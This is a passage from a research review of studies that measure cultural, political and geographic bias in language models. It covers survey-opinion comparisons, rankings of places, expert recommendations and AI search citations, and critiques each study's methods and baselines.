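These results suggest that the liberal lean came from post-training, and the groups resemble the young, college-educated raters OpenAI described in an earlier paper. But the models differed in other ways too, and Santurkar and colleagues caution that the raters for OpenAI's commercial models may have been different people. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) also report contrary evidence in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They varied how much training on human feedback an Anthropic model received and found no strong effect on whose opinions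 it resembled.

Durmus and colleagues mainly compared the model's answers with those of people in different countries. They used 2,556 questions from Pew's global polls and the World Values Survey, which interviews representative samples of people around the world. They measured differences using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the probabilities of each answer and ignores the order of the answers. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers could also be more one-sided than those of any country's respondents. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

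Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, collected 1,000 answers to each World Values Survey question from a GPT model and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-3.5. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 nations with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, the model's similarity to a nation fell as that distance grew (r = −0.70). Psychologists call populations at the American end of this range WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

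Atari and colleagues think the training text is the most likely cause. But similarity to the model correlated even more strongly with national income (r = 0.85), and rich countries supply developers and raters as well as web pages.

In the best-known of these studies, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o of May 2024, on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map with 107 countries and territories. They used the ten survey questions behind the map. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and environmental protection. The other runs from traditional to secular values. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned towards self-expression, but they varied on the traditional-secular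 axis. Tao and colleagues name three possible causes of the shared lean, which their data cannot separate: the English prompts, the training text and the values of OpenAI's American staff.

### Whether the pattern persists in current models

It largely does. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Medium 3.5, against 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The people had taken the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. The researchers chose it partly because models have probably memorised both the questions and the published results of the World Values Survey. They put 47 questions to each model 20 times in English, took its commonest answer to each, and compared it with every individual's:

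alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

The models' answers were closer to those of people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs, and further from those of religious people, especially Muslims. The widest gap was between countries, with alignment 0.09 higher for Swedes than for Bulgarians, or about half a step on a five-point scale. The gap between people who felt most and least comfortable on their household's income was 0.04, or a fifth of a step. These differences are consistent but not large, and a Swede and a Bulgarian would often disagree about equally with the same answer from the model.

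People who spend the most time online gave answers closer to the models' than average, but so did those who spend the least. Grouped by type of neighbourhood, people living on farms or in the countryside were closest. These details fit poorly with the idea that models simply share the views of the people who write the web.

The survey comparison provides less evidence on whether models are still closer to liberals, because Wightman and colleagues did not compare left-wing and right-wing voters. They do suspect that questions about gender equality and same-sex couples account for much of the religious gap. Other evidence also suggests that models are closer to liberals, including the left-leaning stances that Ceron and colleagues found in open models.

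Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the mapping exercise on 12 models. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and most of the others were small open models from 2023 and 2024. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten were in the self-expression half, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much nearer the middle than GPT-4o.

The lean also appears when models respond to a situation instead of answering multiple-choice questions. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) scored 840 responses from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini to ten personal dilemmas, in seven languages, and compared them with World Values Survey answers from ten countries. The responses were more individualistic than the survey answers, by 0.76 points on average and by 1.85 in Nigeria. Japan was the exception, with responses less individualistic than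 Japanese survey answers. The study attributes this to an outdated stereotype of Japan.

### Do models favour their developers' countries?

In March 2025, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, asked four models to rate six world leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) on four areas of policy. The models were DeepSeek from China, Mistral from France, and GPT-4o and Grok from the United States. (The article at one point names the smaller GPT-4o mini instead.)

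In absolute terms, the answer to the title's question is mostly no. All four models rated Macron, Biden and Zelenskyy favourably and Putin and Trump unfavourably. DeepSeek consistently preferred Macron to Xi Jinping, and among countries and regions it rated Taiwan and Japan highest. Mistral rated Macron no more favourably than the other models did. Grok rated Zelenskyy very favourably, although Elon Musk, the head of its developer, was criticising him at the time.

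Compared with the other models, however, DeepSeek did favour its home country. It rated Xi, Putin, China and Russia significantly higher than the three Western models did, and it rated Xi higher still in simplified Chinese.

A developer effect of this kind makes it harder to explain a model's opinions by its corpus. If web text alone produced those opinions, two models that had learned from similar text should agree. GPT-4o also became friendlier to China when prompted in Chinese, yet it rated Xi much lower than DeepSeek did. Waight and colleagues found a similar gap between the two companies' models. DeepSeek's developers may have chosen different documents or raters, and may also have added guardrails (rules that restrict what a model may answer). Because developers choose the documents in the corpus, even a "corpus effect" can result from a developer's choice. Surveys measure only a model's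 answers, so they can't separate these causes.

Chang and colleagues found some evidence of guardrails in the reasoning that DeepSeek wrote before answering. In one case, the reasoning described the subject as highly sensitive and included a plan to avoid commenting on Xi's domestic policies. The final answer then declared resolute support for Xi's leadership. The team think this exposes a directive. That is plausible, but a model could also learn such caution from the way people in China write about their leaders.

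Nguyen and Ahmad found that three versions of Qwen2.5, made by China's Alibaba, landed in the same self-expressive half of the map as the American models. This is only weak evidence against the idea that training text determines a model's values, because Chinese companies also train on English web pages (DeepSeek has reported using Common Crawl) and the researchers asked every question in English. The result does show that a developer's nationality is a poor guide to a model's answers.

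A favourable opinion may also affect which claims a model accepts. Chang and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o and DeepSeek to regard a leader more favourably made them agree more with flattering falsehoods, such as the claim that Putin rides bears. The researchers imposed those opinions, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the effect would be with a model's default opinions.

### Wording, order and forced choice

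All these studies assume that a model has opinions stable enough to measure. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested that assumption on the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with. Most earlier studies had forced models to pick one of the listed options. The models gave substantively different answers when they didn't have to pick one. Their answers also varied with the method used to force a choice and the wording of the statement, and changed again when they could reply in their own words. Real users seldom ask an assistant to fill in a questionnaire, so the open replies matter most.

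Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared the size of such shifts with real differences between countries. They put 180 questions to five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In some runs they reversed the order of the options, and in others they asked for the option's number instead of its text. These trivial changes of format often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between 15 countries' answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

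They also re-examined other researchers' claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o did rank the countries when the scale had no midpoint. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, and the ranking disappeared.

Researchers still use the forced-choice format. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* ranks countries by making 2026 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, choose which of two countries they would rather see gain influence. It asks each question in both orders, which addresses the objection that order can affect answers, but it excludes refusals.

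A forced ranking still has some value, because an assistant that explains Sudan's hunger has to put one cause first, and a slight preference could decide which. But a ranking that disappears when the model can decline to choose is not evidence of a strong conviction, and it would be wrong to report it as one.

Nguyen and Ahmad found that the tone of the instructions alone, friendly or combative instead of neutral, moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the cultural map, a distance comparable to those between countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked in 30 wordings how justifiable homosexuality is, and 25 of the other 29 produced a different answer from the first. For each model and question, they calculated

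noise ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, so the differences between models on those questions could be mostly noise. The ratio's denominator is the spread between models, not between countries. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, that spread would be tiny and the ratio high, but the shared lean would still be real.

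Refusals also distort the comparison. In the study by Wightman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave no valid answer 21% of the time, and the researchers then dropped the eight questions that at least one model had not answered. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer Nguyen and Ahmad's questions on homosexuality and abortion. Such questions are among those that best distinguish one culture from another, so without them the comparison relies on milder ones.

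Some questions also make little sense for a model. In the European survey, 21 of the 47 questions describe a person and ask how much the respondent is like them.

### What national averages hide

A model can match a country's average survey answer without agreeing with anyone there. If half a country answers 1 on a five-point question and the other half answers 5, the average is 3, the same as in a country where everyone answers 3. A model that answers 3 matches both averages. Tao and colleagues placed countries on their map by such averages. Durmus and colleagues kept the spread of answers within each country, but they concede that treating a country as one unit hides how much its people disagree.

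Wightman and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing models with individuals. A person's country explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in how closely they matched a model. Fifteen social characteristics, such as education, income and religion, explained a similar amount. Country and characteristics together explained 28% to 43%, so most of the variation is between people from the same country with similar characteristics. Reweighting each country's sample to give all the countries a similar social make-up hardly changed the national gaps, so Sweden's larger share of graduates does not fully explain why it is closer to the models.

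A phrase such as "the model holds Finnish values" is therefore inaccurate, because the model's position on the map changes with the wording and Finns disagree with one another. Comparisons between individual models are nearly as unreliable. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest alignment in the European study, but it also tended to choose the middle of the scale, where an answer is never very far from anyone's.

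The general finding that models are closer to people in rich, Western countries has held up better, across three surveys, several measures of distance, and models from GPT-3 to GPT-5.5. Random instability would weaken such a pattern rather than repeatedly produce it. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites similar evidence on politics from a 2024 study by Rozado, which found that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. A flaw common to all the studies could still produce a consistent result, and most of them used multiple-choice questions in English. The personal dilemmas in seven languages offer some reassurance about both the format and the language, as does the finding by Durmus and colleagues that their model was still closer to Americans than to Russians when asked in Russian.

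### When average opinion is the wrong target

None of this shows that a model should move closer to the average person's views. One of the false statements in the home-country study was that Donald Trump did not lose the 2020 election. A model that matched American opinion on this would give the false answer as often as Americans do. Opinion polls also can't settle the extent of malnutrition in Darfur.

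Evidence alone can't settle other questions. The World Values Survey asks whether employers should put citizens before immigrants when jobs are scarce. Evidence about wages is relevant, but people who accept the same evidence can still disagree about what a country owes to outsiders. A model that always takes one side is adding its own value judgement. Giving the average view instead would still involve a judgement, because someone has to decide whose views to average. It is usually better for the model to describe the disagreement. But if the user asks what a particular group thinks, such as Nigerians, the poll is the evidence and the model's answer should match it.

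Many survey questions mix the two kinds. Pew asks whether men make better business executives than women, which is partly a claim about performance and partly an attitude to women. A model that rejects the statement will look badly aligned with any population that accepts it, but it isn't obvious that the model should change. Santurkar and colleagues make a similar point about racist views, and they offer their measure as a way to examine models, not as a score to maximise. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) measured how closely the survey answers of five models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen, matched those of WEIRD countries, and also checked whether the models' answers conflicted with human rights principles. People dispute those principles too, but the principles give a reason for preferring one answer to another, which an average of survey answers does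 not.

This affects how to interpret the models' closeness to educated people. Graduates may be more likely to know the evidence on a factual question, in which case resembling them is to the model's credit. But most of the European survey asks people how much they resemble a person who has just been described to them, and education doesn't make anyone's answer to that more correct.

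## Audits of which people and places a model brings forward

A model can also favour some people without expressing an opinion, by naming them and leaving others out. The audits in this section count the people a model names when it answers without web search. To judge whether those counts are skewed, auditors have to choose a baseline. If half the physicists a model recommends work in the United States, that is far too many relative to the country's share of the world's population, but it may be about right relative to its share of the most influential research.

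### Choosing ten posts from a hundred

The comparison is simplest when the researchers supply the candidates. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 posts each from Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit, showed a model 100 at a time and asked for its top ten. They tested GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2025 and January 2026. The models received only the first 200 characters of each post's text, without author names or like counts. Three models, three platforms and six instructions made 54 combinations. The team ran each combination 100 times, producing 5,400 top-ten lists (the paper's figure of 540,000 selections counts every post shown).

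For Twitter/X, the team also had two small language models label each author's politics from their profile and posts, and kept a label only when both agreed.

| Author's politics | Share of the pool | Average change in the top tens | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 17.9% | +9.0 points | 26.9% |
| Right | 43.4% | −4.2 points | 39.2% |
| Unknown | 36.6% | −5.0 points | 31.6% |

All three models over-represented left-leaning authors, and Claude passed over right-leaning authors more than the other two did. With the simplest instruction, "Rank these posts", left-leaning authors gained 14.4 points, but the gain varied a lot between instructions.

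On these averages, right-leaning authors are still the largest group in the recommendations, which contradicts Pagan and colleagues' claim that the recommendations invert the political make-up of the pool. The models favoured the left relative to the pool, but their lists still had more right-leaning authors than an even split between left and right would give, and an editor serving a divided audience might prefer an even split. The instructions mostly asked for posts that were interesting, informative or likely to be popular, so the best standard would be what human readers choose from the same hundred posts, but the study does not make that comparison.

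The lean probably comes more from subject matter than from party. On every platform, the models were much more likely to pick polarising posts. When told only to rank the posts, they raised the share of Twitter/X posts about news and social issues from 41% to about 77%, and cut the share about daily life from 29% to about 5%. Pagan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which posts a model would pick. It relied mainly on polarisation, topic and toxicity, and hardly at all on the author's politics. If left-leaning authors in the sample posted more about the news, picking more news posts would be enough to favour them. The pool had only 279 Twitter/X authors, of whom about 50 were left-leaning, so the habits of a few prolific people could also have contributed to the lean.

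The loss of posts about daily life may matter more for whose voices come forward. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter also gave first-person writing lower scores, so a displaced person's account of a day without food could be passed over both when a developer selects training text and when a model picks what to show.

### Ranking countries, cities and neighbourhoods

Places are harder to audit because many of the questions have no correct answer. Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026), in *The silicon gaze*, sent 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini between March and May 2025. Each question forced a choice between two places, as in "Which country has smarter people, Germany, or Brazil?" They used 311 such comparisons across countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods. They chose GPT-4o-mini because its answers differed from GPT-4o's by less than 3% in pilot tests and it cost a twentieth as much.

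CADE Project's *Oxford Internet Institute study finds ChatGPT reinforces global inequalities* reports that ChatGPT tended to rank the United States, Western Europe and parts of East Asia high, while countries in Africa, the Middle East, Latin America and parts of Asia were much more likely to be at the bottom. Within London, New York and Rio de Janeiro, its neighbourhood rankings followed social and racial divisions more closely than any measurable feature of the communities. The American part of the study compared 91 cities, according to Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* (2026). Axios' *What ChatGPT thinks about San Francisco* (2026) reports that the model ranked the city high for food and first for drug use, and rated its residents less attractive and its sense of community weaker.

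These questions need different standards. Surveys and health records can show whether San Francisco has the most drug use, so a high or low ranking there is biased only if it departs from the figures. A poor country may also deserve a low ranking for the growth of its technology sector. No evidence could justify an answer about which country has more beautiful people, so the model should decline, but the prompt didn't allow that. Kerche and colleagues acknowledge that forcing a choice suppresses ambiguity. Forcing a choice also hides how weak a preference may be. For example, GPT-4o's ranking of lives by nationality disappeared once the model could answer "no preference".

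Even so, the direction of the lean needs explaining, since a model with no information about beauty could have picked at random. *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024) had already found that older models rated places with lower socioeconomic conditions worse on both subjective and objective topics. Kerche and colleagues note that the 2024 researchers had expected random answers where facts were lacking. The models probably carry over the generally favourable tone of writing about rich places to questions on which the text has no real evidence.

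Kerche and colleagues' audit of one model over three months can't establish their broader claim that such bias is intrinsic to generative AI and that no developer can correct it. There is some evidence, however, that the pattern extends beyond GPT-4o-mini. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) reports that larger models had stronger biases, that instruction tuning (post-training on example answers) reduced them, and that prompting in Chinese or Russian did not weaken a preference for Western-aligned entities.

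When questions have known answers, a model's answers can be checked against the facts, and a lower score is a fault whatever one thinks about representation. WorldBench, a 2024 project that Kerche and colleagues describe, found that models gave less accurate facts about poorer countries, especially in sub-Saharan Africa. But the type of question may explain part of such a gap. *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested local knowledge with more than 12,000 questions drawn from census data, local news and social media. Results depended heavily on the type of data, and the census questions showed that models were generally weak with numbers.

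Another test measures how much detail a model gives. Kerche and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kim and others, who asked ChatGPT about environmental justice in every county of the United States and found that rural and poorer counties were less likely to get a detailed answer. Comparing each answer with the local problems on record would be fairer than expecting the same number of words for every county, because some counties have more pollution to describe. A short answer about a badly polluted county would then count as a failure.

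### What happens to Nompilo and Schalk

Between September 2025 and February 2026, for *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot to continue two stories about South African characters. One prompt began "[NAME] got out of bed and...". In the other, the character collects a matric certificate, the South African school-leaving qualification, and can't wait to tell the family. Each model continued both stories with each of 12 names that suggested different ethnic groups and genders, producing 96 stories in all. Each model also answered four questions about development, which brought the total to 112 outputs.

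Characters with Black African names tended to live in townships (the segregated settlements that apartheid created) or on the edge of a city, and to have little money and families that had made sacrifices. ChatGPT gave Mthokozisi Sithole a notebook of "goals that sometimes felt impossibly big". Schalk, who has an Afrikaner name, had a timetable that began with that night's celebration and ended with joining the engineering society in February. Descriptions of women focused on their feelings and family ties, while descriptions of men focused on their plans. The fathers of Black male characters were often dead or missing.

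The study is qualitative and gives no counts, so the size of these differences is unknown. The quoted passages also seem, from their content, to answer different prompts. The stories about Mthokozisi and Grok's Nompilo Tshuma appear to answer the one about getting out of bed, and the stories about Schalk the one about the certificate. A school-leaver with a new certificate is much more likely to make plans for next year. McKenna and Tshuma say the contrast was consistent across the outputs, but to judge its size a reader would need to see responses to the same prompt side by side, and preferably a count by someone who could not see the names.

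If the pattern holds, the fact that Black South Africans are on average much poorer than white South Africans would justify a township setting in some of the stories, but not in nearly all of them, because real people called Nompilo lead many kinds of life. (Nompilo Tshuma, an academic at Stellenbosch University, co-wrote the study.) Any average difference between the names is a fault if the standard is equal treatment, but if the standard is realism, the fault is too little variety. A hundred continuations of the same sentence would distinguish these faults, but the study collected only one per name and model.

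Context could override the default. When McKenna gave ChatGPT only her own name, the story took place in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When she was logged in to her account, the character became a higher education researcher in Makhanda, the South African town where she works.

Besides Rodney's theory of underdevelopment, the answers about development also left out Samir Amin, Frantz Fanon and Achille Mbembe, all well-known critics of colonialism and its legacy. When asked how aid organisations should work in Africa, all four models recommended local ownership and capacity building, and none discussed whether aid itself maintains dependency. One of the 16 answers mentioned *Dead Aid*, the Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo's book against aid. McKenna and Tshuma acknowledge that models can write about African thinkers when asked, so the omission reflects what the models select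 by default rather than a lack of knowledge.

It is better for a short answer about why some countries are poor to show a student the main competing explanations than to reflect the bulk of mainstream development economics, because a reader who has never heard of an explanation cannot ask for it. By that standard, leaving the colonial explanation out of every answer is a serious gap. Leaving out Amin would be unremarkable if the answer were meant to reflect the mainstream.

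### Recommending experts

Audits of which scholars a model recommends have the most exact baselines, because databases record who has published what. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open models from 2023 and 2024 to recommend physicists, three times a day for a month. They compared the names with everyone who had published in the journals of the American Physical Society (APS) since 1893. Scholars based in the United States made up 30% of the APS authors but more than half of the recommendations. The models recommended people with Asian names, the largest group in the database, less often than their share of APS authors would predict, and people with white names more often. They also favoured senior and highly cited people, and about half of one model's recommendations were Nobel laureates.

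But one of the prompts asked for "the top 5 most influential experts in the field". Most people who have published a physics paper are not candidates for that list, and a model that named them in proportion to their numbers would be useless here. Citations are an imperfect sign of influence, but a user who asks for influential experts is largely asking for well-cited ones. A fairer comparison would be with the most influential few per cent of physicists, and white or American physicists may or may not still be over-represented by that measure.

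The follow-up by Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, defines a score called parity that makes the role of the baseline explicit. If p is a group's share of the recommendations and q its share of the reference population, then

parity = 1 − ½ × (sum of |p − q| over all groups)

A score of 1 means that the two match. Their study applies it to gender, ethnicity, publications and citations, but Barolo and colleagues' figures for country are easier to work through. If half the names are from the United States and the baseline is 30%, parity is 1 − ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.8. The same list would score 1 against a baseline of the most influential physicists if Americans were half of them, and 0.54 against the world's population, of which Americans are about 4%.

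Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested 22 models, including DeepSeek, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in December 2025 and January 2026. The choice of model affected how accurate the names were and whether the model gave a usable list, but had little effect on how well the lists represented the field.

Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the largest audit, *Whose Name Comes Up?*, the third paper in the series. They sent 928,800 requests to 43 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared the answers with 6.7 million scholars in six disciplines. They then added up four parity scores, for a maximum total of 4. The models that did well on both accuracy and representation scored only 2.2 to 2.4.

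That result looks worse than it is, because a third of the prompts asked for a single name, and one person can't mirror a population. The study sorts scholars into three roughly equal groups by number of publications, so any single name scores about 0.33 on that measure. Asking for ten names instead of one raised the score by about 0.35. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that this rise comes from the arithmetic, not from fairer choices. The arithmetic also means that no model could have reached 4.

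They also varied the asker's stated location. Changing the country affected the recommendations far more than switching between English, German and Spanish. Scholars recommended to someone in Ecuador were about 30 percentage points less likely to work in the asker's country than those recommended to someone in Germany. The study counts a foreign scholar as an error here, though the prompt gave only the asker's location and did not request local people. A foreign recommendation would be more of a problem for a recruiter who needs somebody in Quito than for an Ecuadorian student, who might well want a supervisor abroad.

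The strongest criticism concerns requests that set their own standard, because no choice of comparison population can excuse a failure to meet it. When the prompt asked for junior professors, the models matched the requested career stage about 33 percentage points less often than when it asked for senior ones.

None of the three audits included a model released in 2026. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) also provides contrary evidence. It asked three models, including ChatGPT-4 and the Chinese model GLM, for papers, and found that the gender, race and country of the recommended authors did not differ significantly from the real distribution. Authors from developing countries were slightly over-represented, though not significantly. These results do not prove that there is no difference, but they are a reason not to assume that every request for academic work produces the same skew.

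### Reference lists and memory

Studies also disagree about whether models favour highly cited papers when recommending references. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) cites work by Algaba and others, who found that models writing reference lists reproduced human citation habits with an even stronger preference for highly cited papers. *Who Gets Recommended?* found no tendency to favour highly cited papers. Human reference lists are a doubtful baseline, since researchers often cite what others have cited. A model could match these lists and still omit the most relevant paper. To detect this, experts would have to judge the papers without seeing their citation counts.

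*Prestige over merit* kept the work identical in its test of peer review, so relevance can't explain a preference for prestigious names. This design shows bias in how a model judges work it is given. Lists written from memory are a different problem, because the model may not know the alternatives.

*Remembering Unequally* (2025) asked DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral 8x7B to list researchers' co-authors and compared the answers with bibliographic records. The models systematically favoured highly cited researchers, though results were more balanced in some fields, such as clinical medicine, and in parts of Africa. A model that has learned little about a researcher is unlikely to recommend that person, even if it would assess their work fairly when given it to read. Web search could supply the missing names, but then the search engine also affects who gets cited.

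## Audits of what AI search retrieves and cites

An assistant that searches the web usually links to some of the pages it used, so researchers can count how often it links to each source. These counts reflect the search engine as well as the model, and researchers disagree mostly about how to separate their effects.

### News about Latin America

*Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI assistants with ordinary search engines on 1,901 news events in nine countries, dated 29 April to 29 May 2025. GPT-4o mini turned each headline into a question that someone might type. The team sent the questions to Google, Bing and Yahoo, keeping the first ten results from each, and to four models with web search: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity Sonar. All four models are far behind the assistants of late 2026, and no one has yet replicated the study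 on newer ones.

The team varied the question's language and the user's location to imitate four kinds of user. Locals and tourists ask from inside the country, locals in its language and tourists in English. Members of the diaspora and foreigners ask from the United States, the diaspora in the country's language and foreigners in English. An outlet counted as domestic if it came from the country where the event took place.

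For locals, 41.3% of the news outlets that the search engines returned were domestic. All four models returned a smaller share. The table gives the difference from the average search engine in percentage points, with an asterisk where it could be due to chance:

| Model | Local | Diaspora | Tourist | Foreigner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −3.6 | +1.5* | +5.9 | +3.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −9.2 | −4.1 | +1.0* | −0.4* |
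| Grok 3 | −9.5 | +2.1 | −7.6 | −2.3 |
| Perplexity Sonar | −11.6 | −1.5 | −3.7 | +1.8 |

The first two columns differ only in the user's location, but in the second, every model does 5 to 12 points better relative to the search engines. The search engines therefore responded more strongly than the models to the user being in, say, Peru. Perplexity did not seem to respond to location at all. Much of the gap for locals may come from how an assistant passes the user's location to its search tool, which a developer could change without retraining the model.

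GPT-4o mini's figures are not quite comparable with those of the other three models, because the team could record every page those models retrieved but only the pages that GPT-4o mini cited.

The domestic share of results varied more between countries than between products. Only Brazil and Argentina had a share above 50% in every system, and countries with more websites registered under their own domain, such as .br, generally had higher shares. Google returned the fewest domestic outlets of the three search engines, and its domestic share in Peru differed from the other two by more than 20 percentage points. GPT-4o mini's shortfall for locals is no longer significant when compared with Google alone, and it returned more domestic news than Google did in Peru and El Salvador.

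For some of the questions, there was no reason to expect a domestic source. One that the team filed under Mexico is about a weekend event in the Quad Cities, in the American Midwest, and one under Brazil is about when Hamas will release a hostage. The 41.3% figure therefore probably understates how often search engines show domestic outlets for domestic news. The comparison between systems is more reliable because they all answered the same questions. However, an engine that favours nearby outlets regardless of the subject would still score well.

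To measure diversity, Kerche and colleagues calculated how much the answers to different questions overlap. Pick two answers at random, then pick one outlet from each. The probability C that the two outlets are the same is the average, over all pairs of answers, of

(outlets in both answers) / (outlets in the first × outlets in the second)

and the effective number of outlets is 1/C. If the picks match one time in 25, the system's sources overlap as much as if it drew evenly on 25 outlets. For questions about a single country, the effective numbers were:

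| System | Local | Foreigner |
|---|---|---|
| Bing | 54 | 87 |
| Yahoo | 45 | 83 |
| Google | 24 | 80 |
| Grok 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29 | 33 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 18 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16 | 12 |

For foreigners, every model drew on a narrower range than every search engine. With all nine countries pooled, GPT-4o mini's effective number for foreigners was only 14. The paper's title says language models use less diverse news than search engines, but for locals this depends on the search engine. A Colombian who switched from Google to Grok would have seen a wider range of outlets, while one who switched from Bing to Perplexity would have seen a much narrower range.

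### Does AI search narrow the range of sources?

A larger comparison, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict the Latin American one. The researchers collected 55,936 queries in July and August 2025, most of them from trending topics in the United States, and ran them on Google, Bing and six AI search products: ChatGPT (with GPT-5 Instant), Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Google's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot Search. An AI answer cited 4.3 pages on average, while a page of ordinary search results listed 10.3. Grok cited nothing in 82% of its answers and Gemini nothing in 38%. Even so, the researchers conclude that AI search cites a more diverse set of sites.

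The study gives two findings as evidence that AI search draws on a more diverse set of sites than search engines do. The first is that 37% of all the sites appeared only in AI answers. But the study pooled six AI products and compared them with two search engines, and a larger pool will contain more sites that the smaller one lacks. The second is that all six products had a lower Gini index than the search engines. The index is 0 when every cited site gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a few sites get nearly all of them. The difference from both search engines was statistically significant only for Gemini and Grok, the two products that most often gave answers with no citations.

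The Gini index is a poor measure of diversity when systems cite different numbers of sites. Suppose an engine cites Reuters 50 times and 50 other sites once each, which gives a Gini index of 0.48. If it replaces those 50 sites with five that it cites ten times each, the user sees far fewer sources, but the index falls to 0.33 because the remaining sites are more equal. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition regulators use, moves in the right direction. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares, so it rises from

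50² + 50 × 1² = 2,550

to

50² + 5 × 10² = 3,000.

A single source with all the citations would score 10,000.

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) finds that AI citations of news outlets are more concentrated than readership. It uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) to compare five AI systems' citations of each country's outlets with visits to those outlets. In the median country, citations were 1.23 times as concentrated as visits for Grok, 1.35 times for ChatGPT and 2.08 times for Gemini. However, the HHI overstates concentration when there are few citations. Twenty citations to twenty different outlets still give an HHI of 500, while visits number in the millions, so their count imposes almost no minimum. Carragher and Carley accept that some of the extra concentration may be unavoidable because AI systems cite few sources.

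The effective number of outlets in the Latin American study avoids both problems because it compares different answers with one another. On present evidence, AI search probably narrows the range of news people see when they ask questions in English about other countries. It is unclear whether it also does so for American trending topics, more than a quarter of which were about arts and entertainment.

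The comparison by Zhang and colleagues is more convincing as evidence that AI search does not simply repackage Google's results. For the same query, the sites in an AI answer and those on a search engine's first page overlapped by less than 40% on average, and Google's own AI products differed substantially from Google Search. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites another audit, by Grossman and others, that found low overlap between Google Search, its AI Overviews and Gemini.

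The team also report that every AI product except ChatGPT cited less popular sites than the search engines did. Their figures support this clearly only for Gemini and Copilot. The typical site cited by Perplexity or AI Mode was less popular than Google's but more popular than Bing's.

### Which news outlets get cited

Most audits use questions that researchers wrote or collected. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) used questions from visitors to a site where people compare answers from two AI search models and choose the better one. The data cover 24,069 conversations from March to May 2025, with 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The models gave 366,087 citations, of which 9% were to news outlets.

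OpenAI's models concentrated their news citations on a few outlets. Reuters received 22.8% of them and the Associated Press 12.2%. The top 20 outlets received 67.3%, compared with 31.9% for Google's models and 28.5% for Perplexity's. Using independent data, Zhang and colleagues also found that ChatGPT cited Reuters and the Associated Press more often than the search engines did.

Outlets shared mainly by Republicans on Twitter received about 1% of news citations or less, while those shared mainly by Democrats received between 14.5% and 26.3%. Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias. Outlets in the centre received between 73% and 85%. Among citations to outlets with a quality rating, about 90% or more went to highly rated ones. As in the AllSides test, quality may explain some of the lean, but the data do not include the pages the search engine offered the models, which would be needed to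 work out how much.

The people who chose between answers preferred longer answers, but showed no significant preference for those with better or more politically balanced news sources. A company that tunes its product on such choices would therefore get little signal to improve its sources.

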